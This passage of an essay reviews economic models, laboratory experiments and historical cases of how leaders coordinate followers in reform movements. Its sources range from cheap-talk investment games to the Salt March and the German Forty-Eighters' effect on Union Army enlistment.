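Followers also have to guess whether the leader will change the plan. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, compare a leader who does so to a general who keeps revising orders. Each lieutenant starts guessing where the battle will really take place, and the army disperses.

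In their model, a leader announces a plan, followers act on it, and the leader then receives new information and makes the final decision. Followers know that the leader will want to use the new information, so they rely partly on their own guesses about what it will be. A resolute leader, who trusts the first information too much, changes the plan less and so keeps followers' actions closer together. Some resoluteness is useful unless followers know either everything or nothing. It is most useful when leader and followers are equally well informed, because followers then have reason both to trust their own guesses and to disagree.

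The benefit of a leader overrating their first information can be small. Suppose that information, the new information and each follower's information are all equally accurate. The ideal leader then treats the first information as 12.5 per cent more precise than it is, which reduces the organisation's losses by only 0.2 per cent. A leader who ignored all new information would increase losses by 36 per cent. The model therefore supports a slight reluctance to change course, but not stubbornness.

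Resoluteness is more harmful when the leader's new information comes from watching the followers. Followers who expect the leader to ignore what they do copy the announced plan, so the leader learns nothing. If they expect the leader to pay attention, they act partly on what they know, and the leader can learn from their actions. Both patterns can be equilibria, but the second is impossible if the leader is too resolute. For example, a movement's leader who never changed a plan could stop learning about police tactics from local organisers.

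### When the leader acts first

Citizens who see a leader act first know they won't be acting alone. Kyriazis and Lou found that followers may still not join in if their own information is accurate enough, and their model shows how accurate it has to be.

Let f measure how favourable conditions are. Each participant gains f − 1 plus the share of the other group members who act, so if everyone acts, each gains f. The leader knows f exactly and acts first. Acting can never bring a gain when f is zero or below, so followers who see the leader act know that f is positive and that everyone would gain if all joined.

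When a leader has four followers, a follower whose accurate private signal suggests that f is only slightly above zero would lose by acting if even one of the others stayed at home, and they may have seen equally weak signals. If the signal is rough, f could be much higher than it suggests, so knowing that f is positive is reassuring enough. According to calculations from the model in Kyriazis and Lou, the four followers are certain to copy the leader only if their signals have a typical error above about 0.26. In a very large group, that threshold is about 0.34.

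When the followers' information is almost perfect, coordination is certain only if f is above 0.375. At that level, a follower who expects the leader and half of the other three followers to act neither gains nor loses by acting. A leader who knows that f is 0.3 may therefore do nothing, for fear of acting alone.

This result shows only that failure is possible. An earlier version of the paper, *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022), proves that only one equilibrium exists in which everyone follows a simple rule of acting when conditions look good enough. In that equilibrium, the leader acts whenever f is positive and everybody joins, however accurate the followers' information is. The later version shows that failure remains possible if people know only that everyone is rational.

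A leader who is not perfectly informed cannot always bring about the best outcome. But the group still does at least as well as it would if everyone acted at the same time, because the leader's participation makes joining more worthwhile. The leader and the followers share the same goal, so the followers have no reason to doubt the leader's motives.

### What citizens infer from countermeasures

A regime can also act before the citizens do, with the opposite goal. George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in 2006 that a regime which knows its own strength may reveal something about that strength by defending itself, which can bring back several equilibria. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) works through a version with explicit numbers.

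Suppose again that success is worth 1 to a participant, that taking part costs 0.4 and that private impressions may be wrong by up to 0.1. Without countermeasures, regimes weaker than 0.6 fall. Now let the regime raise the cost of taking part to 0.9, for example by deploying more police, at a cost to itself of 0.125. In one equilibrium, the following happens:

| Regime's strength | Countermeasure | Citizens who act | Result |
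|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.125 | no | more than 90% | regime falls |
| 0.125 to 0.283 | yes | none | regime survives |
| 0.283 to 0.308 | no | at most 12.5% | regime survives |
| above 0.308 | no | none | regime survives |

The weakest regimes do nothing because survival is not worth enough to them to justify the countermeasure, and the strongest do nothing because they face little or no threat. Citizens who see extra police can therefore work out that the regime is neither hopelessly weak nor especially strong.

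Citizens also learn that less than 29 per cent of them could bring the regime down, yet nobody acts, even though each would still gain 0.1 if everyone did. They stay at home because each takes the police as a sign that the others will. If they expected one another to ignore the police, the countermeasure would not be worth its cost and regimes with strengths up to 0.6 would fall. An opposition leader who publicly describes a crackdown as a sign of fear is trying to change expectations in this way.

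Lukyanov also warns that a crackdown can be a "signal of fear" that provokes a larger attack. This is plausible, but in the equilibrium the paper solves, a countermeasure always stops the attack. There are many such equilibria, which differ in how strong a measure citizens expect. If deterring them takes a measure that costs the regime 0.18, regimes with strengths up to 0.18 fall. A costlier measure never helps a regime when citizens have accurate information of their own. When their information is poor, it can help regimes strong enough not to need it, because citizens who see no countermeasure are then less inclined to attack.

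A regime can also try to change what citizens believe about its strength. Chris Edmond's 2013 model of such manipulation assumes that citizens know about it and discount what they hear. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) assumes that citizens take it at face value, and that the opposition leader can spread counter-propaganda. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, counter-propaganda that made the regime look 0.05 weaker to everyone would raise the threshold to 0.64 if citizens believed it, but would leave it at 0.6 if they knew about the distortion and corrected for it.

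Neither side in Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model knows how many committed partisans will attack regardless of what they hear. They find that a regime close to collapse does best to spread no propaganda, while the opposition spreads its own. The opposition spreads more when it has more to gain relative to the effort, when taking part is less of a burden for citizens, and when citizens' private signals are more precise. Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens do not treat the regime's silence as evidence that it is about to fall, although citizens who understood its strategy could do so.

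## What laboratory experiments with leaders found

In a laboratory, researchers can control what the leader and followers know and what each stands to gain, then compare groups with and without a leader. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) used this method in *Fool Me Once* to measure social credibility, a leader's ability to convince people that others will also follow the leader's advice. They divided 690 people at Florida State University into groups of five investors and one adviser. The investors resemble citizens deciding whether to take part, and the adviser resembles a leader who can only talk.

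### The investment game

In each round, every investor starts with 7 units of money. Investors who stay out keep the 7. Those who invest give up the 7 and each receive one unit for every person who invested, plus the quality of the project, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 5. The investors do not know the quality when they choose. The table shows what each person who invests receives.

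| Quality | 1 invests | 2 invest | 3 invest | 4 invest | All 5 invest | What the adviser wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | nobody invests |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | all invest |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | all invest |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | all invest |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | all invest |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | all invest |

At quality 3, investors profit only if all five invest, while at quality 5 three are enough. The adviser earns 10 if the investors do what the adviser wants and 2 otherwise. At quality 1, the adviser wants everyone to invest, although each investor would lose 1. At quality 2, the investors can only break even.

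The adviser sees an estimate of the quality that is right 80 per cent of the time, then recommends investing or not investing. The recommendation is cheap talk from a leader who is keener on action than the followers, who also face a coordination problem.

Several equilibria are possible. In some, investors ignore the adviser and either never invest or always invest. In another, they obey an adviser who recommends investing whenever the estimate is above 0, which is the adviser's best rule in a single round.

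Repeating the game can restrain the adviser. In one equilibrium, the adviser recommends investing only if the estimate is at least 2. If a recommended project turns out to have a quality of 0 or 1, the investors stop investing for two rounds. This threat deters the adviser from recommending projects with an estimate of 1. Because estimates are sometimes wrong, investors also punish honest advisers after about 5 per cent of the rounds in which they are following the advice.

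| Pattern of play | Average for an investor | Average for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever invests | 7.00 | 3.33 |
| Everyone always invests | 7.50 | 8.67 |
| Adviser recommends at estimates of 1 or more, and all obey | 7.73 | 9.47 |
| Adviser recommends at 2 or more, with punishment | 7.76 | about 7.8 |

In theory, restraint lowers the adviser's payoff considerably and hardly helps the investors if all five expect one another to follow the advice. But it makes the advice easier to follow for an investor who doubts one of the others. If the adviser recommends every project with an estimate above 0, the average quality of recommended projects is 2.88. An investor who follows the advice then expects a payoff of 7.88 if the other four do the same, but only 6.88 if one of them stays out. If the adviser waits for an estimate of at least 2, the average quality is 3.26, and an investor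 who follows the advice expects 7.26 even if one of the others stays out.

### Play with and without advice

The investors played the first ten rounds without advice. In the first round 51 per cent invested, but by the tenth only 25 per cent did, and in 73 per cent of groups at most one person invested. Cooper and colleagues designed this stage to produce a history of failure that the adviser would have to overcome.

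The advisers then made recommendations to the same groups for 20 rounds. In the four main versions of the experiment, the average number of people investing in projects of quality 2 or above rose from 1.64 to 2.87 out of five. For projects of quality 0 or 1, it fell from 1.90 to 0.81. Total investment rose only from 1.73 to 2.20, so advice mainly helped people choose when to invest. Both investors and advisers earned more than before.

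Nearly every group followed advice not to invest, which requires no confidence in anyone else. When the advice was to invest, the most common response was for all five members to do so, but about half the time fewer did. Some groups almost always invested fully, while others hardly invested at all. In the basic version, advisers earned an average of 4.74, about half of what they would have earned if investors had always followed the rule that was best for advisers.

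### Why restraint paid

Only 12 of the 84 advisers in these versions (14 per cent) consistently used that rule. Another 24 waited for an estimate of at least 2, and 20 used stricter rules. The remaining 28 followed no consistent rule. When the advisers later moved to new groups, the number using the least restrained rule fell to six.

In groups that had almost stopped investing before the adviser spoke, advisers who waited for an estimate of at least 2 did best and were more than twice as likely as the others to earn more than the median adviser. Stricter advisers did worse because they also passed over projects that could have made everyone money. This comparison is not conclusive, because the advisers chose their own rules, and those with cooperative investors may have found it easier to stay restrained.

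Cooper and colleagues tested the unrestrained rule directly in 16 further groups, where a computer recommended every project with an estimate above 0. The investors knew that the computer followed a fixed rule, but not which one. They followed 67 per cent of its advice, while investors in the basic version followed 80 per cent of the advice they got from people. Members of the same group made different choices in 41 per cent of rounds, compared with 31 per cent in the basic version.

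After controlling for luck and the groups' earlier play, advisers earned no more from the computer's recommendations than from those of human advisers. Investors averaged 6.91, less than the 7 they could have had by never investing. They did worse than with human advice, but the difference is only weakly significant, and some of it may have arisen because investors had no reason to punish a computer that could not change its behaviour. Still, the test shows that a rule that looks ideal for a leader in theory can lose its advantage when followers have to work out what the leader is doing.

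### Bad advice and bad luck

After the adviser recommended a project that turned out to have a quality of 0 or 1, fewer people followed the next two recommendations to invest. By the third recommendation, the estimated effect had almost halved and was no longer statistically significant. This resembles the two-round punishment in the restrained equilibrium, except that investors in the experiment only invested less, whereas those in the equilibrium stop completely.

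Advisers with a poor record were also less persuasive with new groups. For the last 20 rounds, each adviser moved to different investors, who saw a table of that adviser's earlier recommendations and results. Advisers who had never recommended a bad project persuaded an average of 4.08 investors each time they recommended investing. Those who had recommended a bad project once persuaded 3.83, and those who had recommended bad projects at least twice persuaded 2.92.

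Some of this difference could arise because careless advisers went on giving bad advice. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked at how often each adviser had, by chance, received an encouraging estimate of a bad project. Unluckier advisers also had fewer followers later. A reform leader whose first attempt fails through no fault of their own might lose followers too, at least among people who know about the failure.

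### What made advisers more effective

Three versions of the experiment each changed one feature to try to help the adviser. In one, the adviser could also tell investors the estimate, truthfully or not. In another, the investors saw the true estimate after each round. In the last, the adviser's estimate was right 90 per cent of the time instead of 80.

| Version | Adviser's average earnings | Investor's average earnings | Groups in which advice to invest persuaded at least four people on average |
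|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.74 | 7.17 | 43% |
| Adviser can report the estimate | 5.93 | 7.37 | 48% |
| Investors see the estimate afterwards | 4.78 | 7.19 | 57% |
| More accurate estimate | 6.13 | 7.43 | 68% |

Only the more accurate estimate clearly raised earnings. The groups in which the estimate was reported happened to invest more even before they received any advice, which may explain why reporting looks helpful in the table. Better information raised earnings partly by preventing mistakes. It also raised them after accounting for those mistakes, because advisers recommended investment more often and investors were more willing to follow the advice.

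Advisers who could report their estimates told the truth 86 per cent of the time, although they could have gained by exaggerating. Many people dislike lying, and honesty may also protect a reputation. But the reports did not make investors noticeably more likely to follow the advice.

More surprisingly, showing investors the estimate afterwards made little difference. It let them tell an honest mistake from an attempt to mislead, so it should have protected honest advisers from punishment. Perhaps investors cared less about the adviser's honesty than about their own losses.

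### When followers know as much as the leader

In 15 more groups, investors saw the same estimate as the adviser before they chose, so the adviser could tell them nothing new about the project. Even so, an average of 4.00 people followed each recommendation to invest, compared with 4.01 in the basic version.

This result is the experiment's best evidence that a leader can get people to act just by coordinating them. Each investor already knew how good the project was likely to be, and the recommendation helped mainly by indicating what the others would do.

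Sharing the estimate also benefited investors, who averaged 7.83 instead of 7.17. This was partly because these groups happened to get better projects, but some of the gain remained after adjusting for this, since investors were less likely to put money into projects of quality 1 or 2. They could protect themselves from the adviser's bias and still use the adviser's help to act together.

In Kyriazis and Lou's model, accurate private information can make followers harder to lead. This result does not contradict the model, because here all five investors saw the same estimate and knew that the others had seen it.

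### Leading by example: information or reciprocity?

In Hermalin's theory, followers copy a leader's effort because they infer from it that effort is worthwhile. They might also copy it out of reciprocity, a wish to return a kindness. If followers already know whether effort is worthwhile, they learn nothing from the leader's effort, so any remaining copying must have another cause.

Potters and colleagues used this difference to test their two-person game on 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 18 rounds, with changing partners, students either kept 40 pence or made a contribution that paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence. A contribution that paid 30 pence left the contributor 10 pence worse off but the pair 20 pence better off. The leader always knew the return. In some sessions the follower knew it too, and in some the follower could see the leader's choice before choosing.

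The table shows how often people contributed when the return was 30 pence.

| Who knew the return | Leader, choice hidden | Leader, choice seen | Follower, leader's choice hidden | Follower, leader's choice seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 15% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Both players | 16% | 27% | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the return, letting the follower see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about 50 per cent across all three returns. Followers copied 81 per cent of the leaders' contributions and 92 per cent of their refusals.

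When both leader and follower knew that the return was 30 pence, followers copied only a third of leaders' contributions and never contributed if the leader had not. For a leader to break even at this return, contributing has to raise the probability that the follower contributes by one-third (33 percentage points), since 30 × (1 + ⅓) = 40. Followers therefore reciprocated just often enough for leaders to break even, but most leaders did not contribute. This discouraged followers, who contributed less than when they could not see the leader's choice. Total contributions did not change significantly.

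Signalling therefore explains most of the benefit of leadership in this game. The results give less support to the idea that a group does better when its followers don't know the facts. Pairs earned slightly more when only the leader knew the return, as the theory predicts, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The gain was small partly because uninformed followers sometimes failed to contribute when the return was 60 pence. Each failure cost the pair 80 pence, four times as much as a failure at 30 pence.

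*Leadership in Teams*, a 2002 experiment by Claude Meidinger and Marie Claire Villeval, found the opposite, that leading by example works more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues point out that its game was more complicated and had several equilibria, none of which was efficient or gave leader and follower equal payoffs. Its participants also interacted repeatedly, which gave them more opportunity to return favours. Both findings could therefore be right, with Meidinger and Villeval's applying more to villagers who will go on living together and the one from the Nottingham students applying more to marchers who have never met.

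Meidinger and Villeval also let leaders give up part of their own payoff. This worked as an honest signal when the money was lost, but not when it went to the follower. The leader pays in both cases, so cost alone does not explain the difference. A follower may see a gift as an attempt to buy cooperation. If so, a leader who hands out money would gain less trust than one who visibly loses it.

Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) let team members sort themselves into leaders and followers. When members had different information about the team's productivity, those with higher expectations led and those with lower expectations followed. This pattern did not appear when the experimenters removed the uncertainty. These results support signalling and suggest that informed people may step forward without being appointed. But the pattern also did not appear when the payoffs created a prisoner's dilemma,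 in which each person does better by holding back whatever the others do.

*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, a meta-analysis, finds that leaders significantly increase contributions overall. On average, followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives, so leaders benefit less than followers, and few people are willing to lead. Leaders are still usually no worse off than the average member of a leaderless group. Rewards and punishments make leadership more effective, and frequent changes of leader make it less so.

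Despite the positive average, many results were disappointing. Eisenkopf and Koelpin (2021) list four studies that did not confirm the positive effect. Yu and Kocher (2020) found only a small effect in groups whose members benefited unequally from contributions, whether leaders volunteered or the experimenters appointed them. This is discouraging for reform, which seldom benefits everyone equally.

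### Vague and false messages

In *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters used a similar game, again with three possible returns, but let the leader send the follower a message describing the return as well as contribute first.

Leaders often exaggerated the intermediate return when their messages had to be precise. When they were allowed to be vague, they were vague about the intermediate return and precise about the high one. A careful follower could therefore have taken a vague message as a reason not to contribute. But followers paid little attention to the messages and copied what the leader did, so cooperation survived.

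In *Lying about what you know or about what you do?* (2013), the same researchers hid the leader's contribution, so followers could rely only on what the leader said. Leaders lied and free-rode less when they talked about their own contribution than when they talked about the return, although in theory the topic should not matter. This is apparently because "I will contribute" is a promise. Asking leaders what they will do themselves may therefore produce a more reliable answer than asking them about the prospects for success.

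Followers also consider a leader's reasons to deceive them. Wilson and Rhodes (1997) studied games in which people only had to choose the same action as one another. According to Cooper and colleagues, Wilson and Rhodes found that a leader's suggestion improved coordination, but helped less as it became more likely that the leader could gain by misleading the group.

### Moving a group out of a bad equilibrium

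Some of the hardest tests of leadership use the weak-link game, in which everyone's result depends on the person who makes the least effort. A secret plan is similar, because one careless member can ruin it for everyone. In an example from Weber's *The Economics of Effective Leadership* (2015), each person gets 200 if all make full effort and 100 if nobody makes any, but someone who makes full effort while another member makes none gets 0.

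If the choice is between full effort and none, full effort is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will also make it. A person with one partner has to be 50 per cent sure of that partner, but if she is relying on nine others who decide independently, she has to be about 93 per cent sure of each.

In 2001, Weber and three colleagues tested randomly chosen leaders in this kind of game, in an experiment described in *The illusion of leadership*. After the second of eight rounds, the leaders gave a short speech encouraging their group. The speech worked for pairs but not for groups of ten, according to *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013). People still credited or blamed the leaders for results that depended on group size. A leader's record may therefore partly reflect how easy the group was to lead.

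Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, made the game harsher. Their 252 participants played in groups of four, and each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. A person's payoff in points was

200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 40, each gets 240, compared with only 200 if everyone chooses 0. But a person who chooses 40 gets nothing if even one other member chooses 0. Choosing 40 over 0 therefore makes sense only if the chance that all the others will do the same is at least five in six. If the three others decide independently, a person must be about 94 per cent sure that each of them will choose 40.

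After ten rounds without a leader, the lowest effort was zero in 32 of 35 groups. A leader then joined most of these groups and either suggested an effort level to the others or chose their own first, where the others could see it. Average effort rose in the next round, but ten rounds later the lowest effort was zero again in every group where it had been zero before.

Leaders did better when they were present from the start. After ten rounds, every member was still making some effort in 9 of 28 such groups, four with leaders who made suggestions and five with leaders who went first. The number fell to six in the first round after the leaders' role ended.

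Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every choice the leader might make. Most either matched the leader or chose zero whatever the leader did. In sessions where groups had first played without a leader, about 30 per cent of followers would have chosen zero in the leader's first round even after a suggestion of 40. If each follower has a 30 per cent chance of doing this, all three will respond to the leader only about a third of the time. By the leader's tenth round, about 75 per cent of followers would have chosen zero.

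Some leaders also undermined their own advice. In the first round of the sessions that began with suggestions, leaders recommended an average effort of 30 but chose an average of 21 themselves. Six of the 14 chose a different effort from the one they suggested.

People lost points when attempts at cooperation failed. Over all 20 rounds, people in groups that had a leader for half the time averaged 191 points, not significantly more than the 183 in groups that never had one. Anyone could have earned 200 by choosing zero in every round.

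Leading by example worked somewhat better in the experiment by Cartwright and colleagues, where the possible gain from full effort was as large as the possible loss. Players chose a number from 1 to 7. In groups of four without a leader, they earned an average of 0.69 per round, about what they would have earned by always choosing 1. The average rose to 0.74 with an appointed leader and 0.80 with a volunteer, although the difference between these two was not significant. Groups of three without a leader earned even more, averaging 0.87.

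When a leader chose 7, the followers' average choice was 5.5, compared with 3.0 in leaderless groups of the same size. But leaders chose 7 only 34 per cent of the time, and they chose 1 in 24 per cent of rounds. Cartwright and colleagues therefore mainly blamed the leaders. In the harsher game, both leaders and followers contributed to the failure.

Leaders may achieve more with richer messages than with a number or a single speech. Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015) let leaders write freely to their groups in a game with the same basic payoffs as the harsher one. Dong and colleagues report that this moved groups towards higher effort. Cooper and colleagues report that it worked better when the group had elected the leader than when the experimenters had chosen one at random. An election may help because it shows each member that others already support the leader.

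Some experiments also increased the payments for coordinating, so messages were not always the only thing that changed. In experiments that compared the two, messages often did more than higher payments to move groups to a better equilibrium.

### From the laboratory to a movement

None of these groups had more than ten members. Adding people makes a weak-link game much harder, but most protests and strikes can succeed without everybody. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment, high-quality projects could also succeed without every investor, but there were always five investors, so the results do not show whether a recommendation would coordinate thousands of people as well as it coordinates five. The investors also saw after every round exactly how many had invested, whereas people in a large movement often have only a rough idea of how many others are taking part.

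The sums were small. In the investment game 25 units were worth a dollar, so the worst mistake, investing alone in a project of quality 0, cost 24 cents. People may be much more cautious when they could lose their job or go to prison. The weak-link experiments suggest that risk matters even at low stakes, because groups did worse when the possible loss was five times the possible gain than when the two were equal. But those experiments also differed in other ways, and none of them reproduced the fear of a violent regime.

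Participants also knew more about their leaders than citizens usually do. The investors had a table of the adviser's payoffs, so they knew when the adviser would gain at their expense. Citizens in Majumdar and Mukand's model, by contrast, have to judge whether the leader is congruent or self-interested.

The benefits of restraint depend on repeated interaction. Advisers in the investment game had 20 rounds to build or lose trust. In theory, they had no reason to hold back in the last round, and a leader who expects to issue only one call has no reason to hold back at all.

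Leading by example seems to need less practice. In the first round of the Nottingham experiment, when only the leader knew the return, 75 per cent of leaders who saw the intermediate return contributed, and followers copied 69 per cent of all contributions. Potters and colleagues had told participants that their partner would change after every round, so they had little reason to build a reputation. This first round is closer to a movement's first call to action, although a follower could lose at most 40 pence by copying the leader.

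## What reform movements and field studies show

Historical cases and field studies show how people behave when the stakes are real, but they make it harder to tell what the leader contributed. A leader who calls for action at a favourable moment will look effective even if people would have acted anyway.

### The Salt March

Majumdar and Mukand use Gandhi's 1930 Salt March to illustrate their model. In their account, Gandhi recognised how effective civil disobedience could be, chose a simple symbol that everyone understood, and could rely on committed followers in the Congress Party.

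In early March 1930, Gandhi wrote to the viceroy that he planned to break the salt law. He then walked to the coast for more than three weeks with about 80 companions while newspapers followed his progress. By the time he reached Dandi, people across India knew what he would do there and knew that others knew it too. The choice of salt also made trust in Gandhi less important, because villagers all ate salt and paid the tax on it, so they did not need him to tell them who would gain from ending the tax.

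The case fits less well with the model's assumption that the leader is better informed. Gandhi had no secret information about British weakness. Several of his Congress colleagues at first doubted that salt was a good target, and he seems to have had better judgement than they did about the same facts.

Conditions in 1930 also favoured a revolt. Crop prices were collapsing in the Depression, which gave farmers their own reasons to defy the government, and Congress had already declared that it wanted full independence. The march had mixed results. In a pact with Gandhi in March 1931, the government allowed people in salt-producing areas to collect salt for their own use, but it kept the tax. Majumdar and Mukand call the march the first shot in the fall of British rule, but India became independent 17 years after the march, following a world war.

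Congress resumed civil disobedience in January 1932, when Gandhi's reputation was at least as high as it had been in 1930. This time the government arrested him and other leaders within days, and the movement faded over the next two years. A famous leader and a committed core were therefore not enough to sustain the movement when the government was ready to act quickly.

The elements of the model occurred together in the Salt March, but that does not establish that the march would have failed without the committed core. A historian could test this by comparing districts that had many Congress workers before 1930 with similar districts that had few.

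### The fast of 1932

Gandhi's campaign against untouchability is the more detailed of the two illustrations. Under the caste system, other Hindus avoided all contact with people they considered untouchable and left them the dirtiest work. Gandhi's opportunity came when the British proposed that untouchables should elect their own representatives separately from other Hindus. After he began a fast to the death, high-caste Hindus ate in public with street sweepers and cobblers. Majumdar and Mukand match this story to their model, with Gandhi's years in Indian villages as his search for information, his followers in and outside Congress as the committed core, and the fast as an effective way to communicate.

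This account leaves out B. R. Ambedkar, the most prominent leader of the untouchables, who was born into an untouchable caste himself. Ambedkar had asked for separate electorates because he expected that higher-caste voters would otherwise decide who represented his people. Gandhi's fast was a protest against this measure. With Gandhi's life at risk, Ambedkar gave way in September 1932 and accepted joint electorates in return for about twice as many reserved seats.

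It is therefore unclear whether this was a broad-gain state, as Majumdar and Mukand assume. Gandhi's supporters believed that separate electorates would divide Hindus permanently and leave untouchables isolated. Ambedkar thought that Gandhi had protected the power of the higher castes. The fast showed that Gandhi was willing to die for his view, but not who would benefit from it. Behaviour also changed less than the scenes in the streets suggested. India's constitution outlawed untouchability in 1950, but the practice has still not disappeared.

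In Majumdar and Mukand's account, Deng Xiaoping wanted to revive China's market reforms in 1992, but his opponents were strong in Beijing and the party controlled the media there. He toured southern China instead, where many people had already gained from reform, so his supporters did not have to guess who would gain. Thousands of letters and cables supporting him reached party headquarters. But Deng also had allies in the army and the party leadership, and the letters may have mattered less than the support of these few powerful people.

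In Majumdar and Mukand's model, self-interested leaders attempt both broad and narrow reforms, so if autocracies have more of these leaders, their results should vary more. Majumdar and Mukand also cite two cross-country studies that found greater variation in economic outcomes under autocracy. This fits the model, but one would also expect it if autocrats can impose good or bad policies without anyone's voluntary participation.

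### A prime minister's account of his own reforms

Matata Ponyo Mapon and Tsasa (2021), in *Leadership et changements institutionnels*, apply nearly the same model to reforms in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They do not cite Majumdar and Mukand and attribute their framework to a 1983 game theory textbook.

Two of their formulas contain errors. The first is the formula for what citizens should believe after a call. Let p₂ be the chance that a feasible reform benefits only a minority, and s the chance that the leader shares the majority's interests. Their table of probabilities defines p₂ in this way, but their formula treats it as the chance of a broad gain:

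p₂ / (p₂ + (1 − s)(1 − p₂)).

With the probabilities in their table, the formula should be

(1 − p₂) / ((1 − p₂) + (1 − s)p₂).

The table below compares the two for s = 0.5.

| Share of feasible reforms that are narrow (p₂) | Belief in a broad gain, as printed | Belief in a broad gain, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, no reform ever benefits the majority, yet the printed formula makes citizens certain that this one will.

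The second error is in the participation cutoff, the highest cost at which a citizen still takes part. In the notation used for the trusted leader, they print

c* = y / [1/(pτG) + (1 − y)/cH],

although their own earlier equations give a minus sign in place of the plus. With the baseline numbers (pτG = 4.8, cH = 6 and y = 0.2), the correct cutoff is 2.67, while the printed formula gives 0.59. That figure cannot be an equilibrium. It would be right only if citizens expected 7 per cent of the population to act, but 17 per cent would then do so. The printed formula also makes the cutoff rise when the maximum cost of taking part rises, whereas Matata Ponyo Mapon and Tsasa correctly write that participation falls. They repeat the plus sign in the version for a leader with suspect motives.

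These errors do not affect the evidence about the Congo, because the paper never puts Congolese numbers into the formulas. Its definitions are a bigger problem. It calls only congruent politicians "leaders", so its conclusion that reforms can benefit the majority when politicians show leadership is true by definition. The abstract reverses this conclusion, saying that the majority can benefit when politicians are truly "partisan", the paper's term for self-interested politicians.

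Their best-documented reform changed how the state paid its employees. State accountants used to collect the wages in cash and distribute them as they saw fit. From 2011 the government paid a growing number of employees through bank accounts instead. The share rose from 3 per cent in 2011 to 34 per cent in 2012, 70 per cent in 2013 and 83 per cent in 2016. (Another table in the paper gives 95 per cent for the end of 2015, where the first has 76 per cent. The two may count different groups of employees.)

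This is a substantial change, but it is weak evidence for a model of mobilisation. An employee with a bank account could receive her wages whether or not her colleagues had accounts, so she had little reason to wonder how many others would take part. The government also paid the account fees, and 15 banks joined because they wanted customers. The people who lost out were those who had profited from handling the cash, and the government could overrule them.

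Augustin Matata Ponyo Mapon, the first author, was finance minister from 2010 to 2012 and prime minister from 2012 to 2016, as disclosed in a footnote to the paper. He is therefore a valuable witness to how the government designed the reforms and to the obstacles the paper describes, such as employees' distrust of banks and weak computer links between ministries. But he is poorly placed to judge his own motives or how much of the improvement was due to him, and he and Tsasa offer no evidence of what citizens believed about either.

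They also report that the World Bank raised its rating of the country's policies and institutions from 2.7 to 2.9 in 2013. By then the Congo had received debt relief and had been working with the International Monetary Fund for years. Without a comparison to a similar country or to ministries that did not reform, the rating cannot show how much the prime minister's leadership contributed to the increase.

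### Exiled revolutionaries and the Union Army

The failed German revolutions of 1848–49 gave researchers a better way to measure a leader's effect. The victorious governments drove many revolutionaries into exile, and hundreds of them, known as the Forty-Eighters, settled in the United States. There they campaigned against slavery and later encouraged men to fight for the North in the Civil War. Dippel and Heblich (2021), in *Leadership in Social Movements*, found that enlistment in the Union Army was two-thirds higher in towns where Forty-Eighters had settled. Their 2018 working paper, *Leadership and Social Movements*, put the difference at eight extra recruits for every 100 adult men, which implies an increase from about 12 to 20.

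Few men enlisted in the American Civil War for the money. A private earned about 13 dollars a month, less than a farmhand, and the war killed about 620,000 men in total. Yet almost 95 per cent of northern soldiers were volunteers.

The Forty-Eighters may have chosen towns that already opposed slavery. To address this, Dippel and Heblich compared 55 of the towns with about 200 others that were similar in size, German population and other respects. Without this matching, the difference in enlistment was larger, at about 90 per cent, so part of that difference came from the kind of town the exiles chose. They also found that other Germans who had arrived in the same years, and often settled in the same places, made no detectable difference to enlistment once the calculation included the Forty-Eighters.

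Their last check used the voyage to America. Most Forty-Eighters left in a hurry, travelled alone and had no planned destination, so the people they happened to meet on board could influence where they went. Dippel and Heblich traced 152 of them to 136 ships and used the other passengers' intended destinations to predict where each exile would settle. This gave an effect of about the same size. The fellow passengers might have influenced the towns directly, but that is less likely because other German immigrants had no measurable effect.

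Just under half of the army records did not name the soldier's home town, and nearly a third still lacked one after Dippel and Heblich matched the records to the census. They also had to leave out cities such as Philadelphia and Cincinnati, which had no comparable counterpart in the same state. Even so, their study is the strongest historical evidence that leaders can persuade more people to take part at great personal risk. The exiles had become leaders in Germany more than ten years before the war, so the researchers could identify them as leaders without relying on whether Americans later followed them.

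The Forty-Eighters' effect also depended on timing. In their first years in America they were busy earning a living and took little part in politics. They became active after 1854, when the Kansas-Nebraska Act reopened the national conflict over slavery. Since all the towns in the comparison went through the same conflict and war, the study measures what leaders add when conditions are already favourable.

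It is less clear how the Forty-Eighters persuaded people. Some of their arguments were about who would gain from abolition. Friedrich Kapp, a Forty-Eighter in New York, described slavery as part of a struggle between a small privileged class and everyone else, which gave white workers a stake in ending it. The exiles may also have been more believable because they had already lost their homes for similar ideals. Many of them founded newspapers or joined the Turner Societies, German gymnastics clubs that had become political. Club members often enlisted together, so each man knew he would not be going alone. Dippel and Heblich estimate that newspapers and clubs account for about a third of the exiles' effect.

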